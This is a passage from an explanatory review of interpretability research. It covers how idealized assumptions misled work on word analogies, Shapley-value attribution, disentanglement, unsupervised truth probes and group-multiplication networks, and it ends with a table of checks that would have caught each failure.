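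Linzen also tried methods that don't use the step. In one set of vectors, the standard method solved 60 percent of the problems on average, and choosing the nearest neighbour of the starting word solved 24 percent. For plurals, the nearest neighbour was right 70 percent of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction was right 45 percent of the time. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the steps are consistent, but it lowered accuracy on American cities and their states from 69 to 17 percent. The standard method always beat the alternatives, so the steps contain some information about the relation.

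The restriction also distorted research on social bias. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) reported that removing the restriction reduced accuracy on the standard test from 74 to 21 percent. They also examined the widely quoted analogy "he is to doctor as she is to nurse". The restriction had prevented the program from answering "doctor", and it gave that answer once they allowed it. Nissim and colleagues stress that word vectors do contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to measure them.

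Later theories replaced the early assumptions. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the linear relationship with explicit error terms, which show what has to be small. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) treats each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, each of which affects the surrounding words independently. For example, two words might occur together 1.5 times as often as chance if they agree in gender and 0.5 times as often if they differ, with corresponding factors of 1.2 and 0.8 for royalty. "King" and "woman" differ in both, so their combined factor is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums with one term for each attribute. Vectors calculated from the logarithms are therefore also sums, and "king" − "man" + "woman" equals "queen" exactly.

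Karkada and colleagues describe the attributes in this theory as "weakly correlated", but the proof assumes that they act independently. Korchinski and colleagues add evidence that other violations do little harm. Random noise in the matrix grows with the square root of the number of words, while the eigenvalue gaps grow almost in proportion to that number, so the analogies withstand noise when the vocabulary is large. The analogies also survived in simulations that removed 85 percent of the words, and in Wikipedia data after the researchers erased the entries for the pairs being tested. But the simulations removed words at random, which leaves the attributes nearly uncorrelated among the remaining words. Real vocabularies lack particular combinations of attributes, and this kind of violation could matter more.

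*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) describes a single transformation of existing word vectors, trained on 123,454 analogies to bring the four words in each closer to forming a parallelogram. The transformed vectors predicted the answers of both people and language models better than the originals did. This supports the parallelogram as an account of what makes an analogy good, but it also shows that the original vectors only partly had this structure.

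### Sharing credit among correlated features

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction for one case among its input features. The most popular method uses the Shapley value from game theory. To compute it, we reveal the features one at a time, record how much each changes the expected output, and average over all possible orders. This requires an expected output when only some features are known.

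Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, whose software SHAP made the method popular in 2017, defined a model's output when only some features are known as its average output over cases that share the known values. According to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), this average is hard to calculate, so the software filled in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Lundberg and Lee justified the shortcut by assuming that the features are independent.

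A simple model with two features, x₁ and x₂, shows the effect of the assumption. Its output is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. In the case we want to explain, both equal 1.

| Known features | Expected output if treated as independent | Expected output given the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
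| x₂ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we reveal x₂ second, it adds nothing in either column. If we reveal it first, it adds 0 under independence and 0.9 when we respect the correlation. Its credit is the average over the two orders, which is 0 under independence and 0.45 with the correlation. The corresponding credits for x₁ are 1 and 0.55. With a correlation of r, the two methods differ by r/2, so a correlation of 0.1 would change the credits by only 0.05.

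Janzing and colleagues argue that x₂ should get a credit of 0, not 0.45, even though the features are not independent. The model doesn't use x₂, so changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed can't affect the output. They considered the shortcut better than the definition it was meant to approximate, and they warned other researchers against "improving" it.

Treating the features as independent also causes problems, because it requires the model's output for combinations that hardly ever occur. When x₁ is 1, for example, a value of −1 for x₂ is more than four standard deviations from its expected value of 0.9. The credits can then depend on behaviour that never affects a real prediction. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ would agree on every real case, but all the credit would go to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations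 as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems, since respecting the correlation requires a further model of how the features are related.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the question. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's features in the order each version ranked them. Following the independent version's ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster, so that version was more useful to applicants who wanted to know what the model responds to. In a second experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. The version that respects correlations found more of the 40, because the model had picked some genes from a correlated group and ignored others that were just as informative.

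The 0 means that the model doesn't use x₂, and the 0.45 reflects the information x₂ gives about the output. Neither number is a general measure of importance. The 0.45 doesn't mean that x₂ causes anything, since a third factor could explain the correlation. It also depends on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues built a model of mortality that didn't use body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, it received some of the credit and the other features received relatively less.

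### When the credit doesn't answer the question

A later result shows that fixing the independence assumption would not have been enough. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider people who use credits to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly. Their theorem doesn't assume independent features. It covers every method with two properties:

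- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

The problem arises even in a model with one feature, where features can't be correlated. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and we want to explain the prediction at x = 0. By completeness, the credit is f(0) minus the average output. The models f = x, f = −x and f = 0 all get a credit of 0, although the first rises with x, the second falls and the third doesn't change.

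Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For any credit and any behaviour near the case being explained, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with both, so no rule based on the credit alone is guaranteed to beat guessing. The version that gives x₂ a credit of 0.45 isn't linear in this sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it when features are correlated. With a single feature, however, the two versions are the same and both fail.

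The theorem concerns the worst case, which might not arise in trained networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the credits could show whether to raise or lower a feature, and which features the model is insensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients, another complete and linear method, performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did better on some tabular datasets, but not on images.

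The proposed alternative is to change the feature and rerun the model. With ten features and models whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90 percent of the models that respond to a small change, with no false alarms.

More recent work has begun to separate the questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the independent version for debugging a model and the other version for measuring how well a feature predicts the output in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If one model relies more on x₁ and an equally good model relies more on x₂, a ranking that is faithful to each model and leaves no ties must change between them, so it can't be stable.

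### Separating the factors behind images

An image of an object depends on factors such as the object's size, colour and position. In a disentangled representation, each factor has its own coordinate. In the 2010s, researchers tried to learn such representations from unlabelled images by training networks to use statistically independent coordinates. They assumed the true factors were independent too, and some networks seemed to recover the factors.

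In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that independence isn't enough to identify the true factors, even when it holds exactly. Suppose size and colour are independent and follow standard bell curves. The coordinates (size + colour)/√2 and (size − colour)/√2 are then also independent and follow the same curves. A network that uses them can produce exactly the same images, so nobody can tell from unlabelled data which pair is right. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. If a network did find the true factors, something other than independence must have led it to them.

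*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) tested existing methods on data that violates the assumption of independent factors. Across 4,260 models, the methods failed to separate correlated factors. The paper also proved that a model with independent coordinates can't both fit such data perfectly and be disentangled, because independent coordinates can't match correlated factors.

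For example, suppose size and redness have a correlation of 0.5 across objects. A network can use size as its first coordinate. To be independent of the first, the second coordinate has to be something like "redder than expected for its size", or (redness − 0.5 × size)/0.87. The network still produces the images perfectly, but raising the first coordinate by 1 while keeping the second fixed also raises redness by 0.5. The second coordinate has a correlation of 0.87 with true redness, compared with 0.995 if size and redness had a correlation of only 0.1. In this example, the distortion therefore grows gradually as the correlation between size and redness increases.

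This is the clearest of the five cases in which a violated assumption caused the failure. The remedy in the 2020 paper was to add a small number of labelled examples instead of refining the assumption, and these were enough to realign the coordinates after training. The same problem has since appeared in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's sparse autoencoders.

### Truth found by consistency

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a language model knows without relying on what it says. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should. It takes questions such as "Is Paris in France?" and records the activations for the question followed by "yes" and for the same question followed by "no". It then trains a linear probe to give each version a probability p of being true by minimizing

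[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would also make the first term zero. The method uses no correct answers, but on average the probe answered questions slightly more accurately than the models did when asked directly.

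Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the same condition. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 if the question mentions France, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true. The same construction works for any way of dividing the questions into two groups. Ten questions can be divided in 1,024 ways, of which only one matches the correct answers and one is their exact opposite.

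A linear probe can use such a feature only if the activations encode it in a suitable form, which the proof doesn't guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and in some settings the method and other unsupervised methods learned a different prominent feature instead of knowledge. They concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. The method works when that feature is truth, which may explain the earlier success.

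The consistency condition is at most slightly idealized, and making it exact would not help. The mistake was to infer truth from consistency because truth implies consistency, which is the same error as inferring an assumption from the geometry it predicts. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have the same problem, because a model may also represent what a character in a story believes. Those beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

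### Networks that multiply group elements

The last case concerns a whole mechanism in a network small enough to study completely. The network works with a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, it has to output the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes that such networks use representation theory, which describes group elements as matrices. The network turns each input into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and converts the result back into a group element. On a clock, for example, five hours is a rotation by 150 degrees and nine hours is a rotation by 270 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The circles that Prieto and colleagues found in their network for addition with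 remainders fit this scheme. The paper offers four lines of evidence.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the experiments for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Its explanation uses cosets, equal-sized parts into which a group can be divided. For example, we can sort the 120 rearrangements of five objects into five sets of 24 according to where they send the last object. If the first rearrangement moves that object to position 3, and the second moves whatever is in position 3 to position 1, the combination moves it to position 1. Enough facts of this kind determine the answer without any multiplication of general matrices.

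The two accounts are hard to tell apart because their mathematics overlaps. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when the last object goes to position 3. Its activity is one entry of a 5 × 5 matrix that describes the rearrangement. Apart from a constant, that entry can be written in terms of a standard 4 × 4 representation of the group. A researcher who tests the neuron's activity against the representation will find a perfect match even though the neuron only tracks one object, so the match supports both accounts.

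### Accuracy bounds as a measure of an explanation

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained. It proposes a more complete account that combines them, and tests this account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each trained network.

The 120 rearrangements form only 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, so anyone can find the network's exact accuracy by trying them all, without understanding how it works. A compact proof must guarantee an accuracy with less computation, which is possible only by relying on the structure that the explanation describes. If the explanation is accurate, the guaranteed accuracy can be close to the real one, but if it leaves out something important, the proof must cover the worst case for the missing part, and the guarantee becomes weak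 or useless.

A simple proof of this kind might go as follows:

1. Build the idealized network that the explanation describes, and show that it always gives the right answer a score at least 10 points above any other.
2. Measure how far the trained network's weights are from the idealized ones, and calculate the most that this difference could change any score.
3. If the limit is 4 points, the right answer could lose 4 and a wrong one could gain 4. The right answer still leads by 2, so the trained network is always correct.
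4. If the limit is 6 points, the lead could disappear, and the proof guarantees nothing, although the network may still be correct.

This is a stability argument for one particular network. It replaces the claim that the network approximately follows an algorithm with a measurement of how much the two differ and a proof of what that difference implies.

The new explanation gave good bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proof failed did not fit the explanation when the researchers examined them. The method therefore identified real exceptions that an average over all networks could have hidden.

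A bound measures how much of the network's performance an explanation can account for, but it can't always show which explanation is right. A weak bound may come from a crude proof rather than a wrong explanation, and even when the bound is strong, another explanation might do equally well, especially when the mathematics overlaps as much as it does here. It is also unclear how far the approach extends to language models, whose correct behaviour isn't exactly defined the way a group operation is.

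### What went wrong, and what would have caught it

Disentanglement appears twice in the table because it failed for two different reasons.

| Case | Main cause | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | The test ruled out the most common wrong answers | Allow the input words as answers, and compare with methods that ignore the step |
| Shapley values | Researchers hadn't settled which question the credit should answer | State the question, then change the feature and rerun the model |
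| Disentanglement, independent factors | Many representations satisfy the assumption | Train again with different random seeds and compare the coordinates |
| Disentanglement, correlated factors | The data violate the assumption | Train on data with a known correlation between the factors |
| Truth directions | Many features satisfy the condition | Add a prominent but irrelevant feature to the questions and see which one the probe finds |
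| Group operations | The evidence fitted more than one mechanism | Derive an accuracy bound from each explanation, and test where their predictions differ |

Of these cases, only the one with correlated factors failed mainly because an assumption was false. In the Shapley value case, correlation exposed an ambiguity that assuming independence had hidden. More realistic data would have changed little in the cases of truth directions and independent factors, because the conclusion didn't follow even under ideal conditions. A control with untrained networks is useful elsewhere, but it would not have settled the dispute over group operations, because both sides were explaining something that training had clearly produced.

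These cases were selected because something went wrong, so they can't show how often claims based on idealized assumptions fail, or how often a violated assumption is the cause. Estimating either rate would require a sample of such claims chosen without regard to how they turned out.
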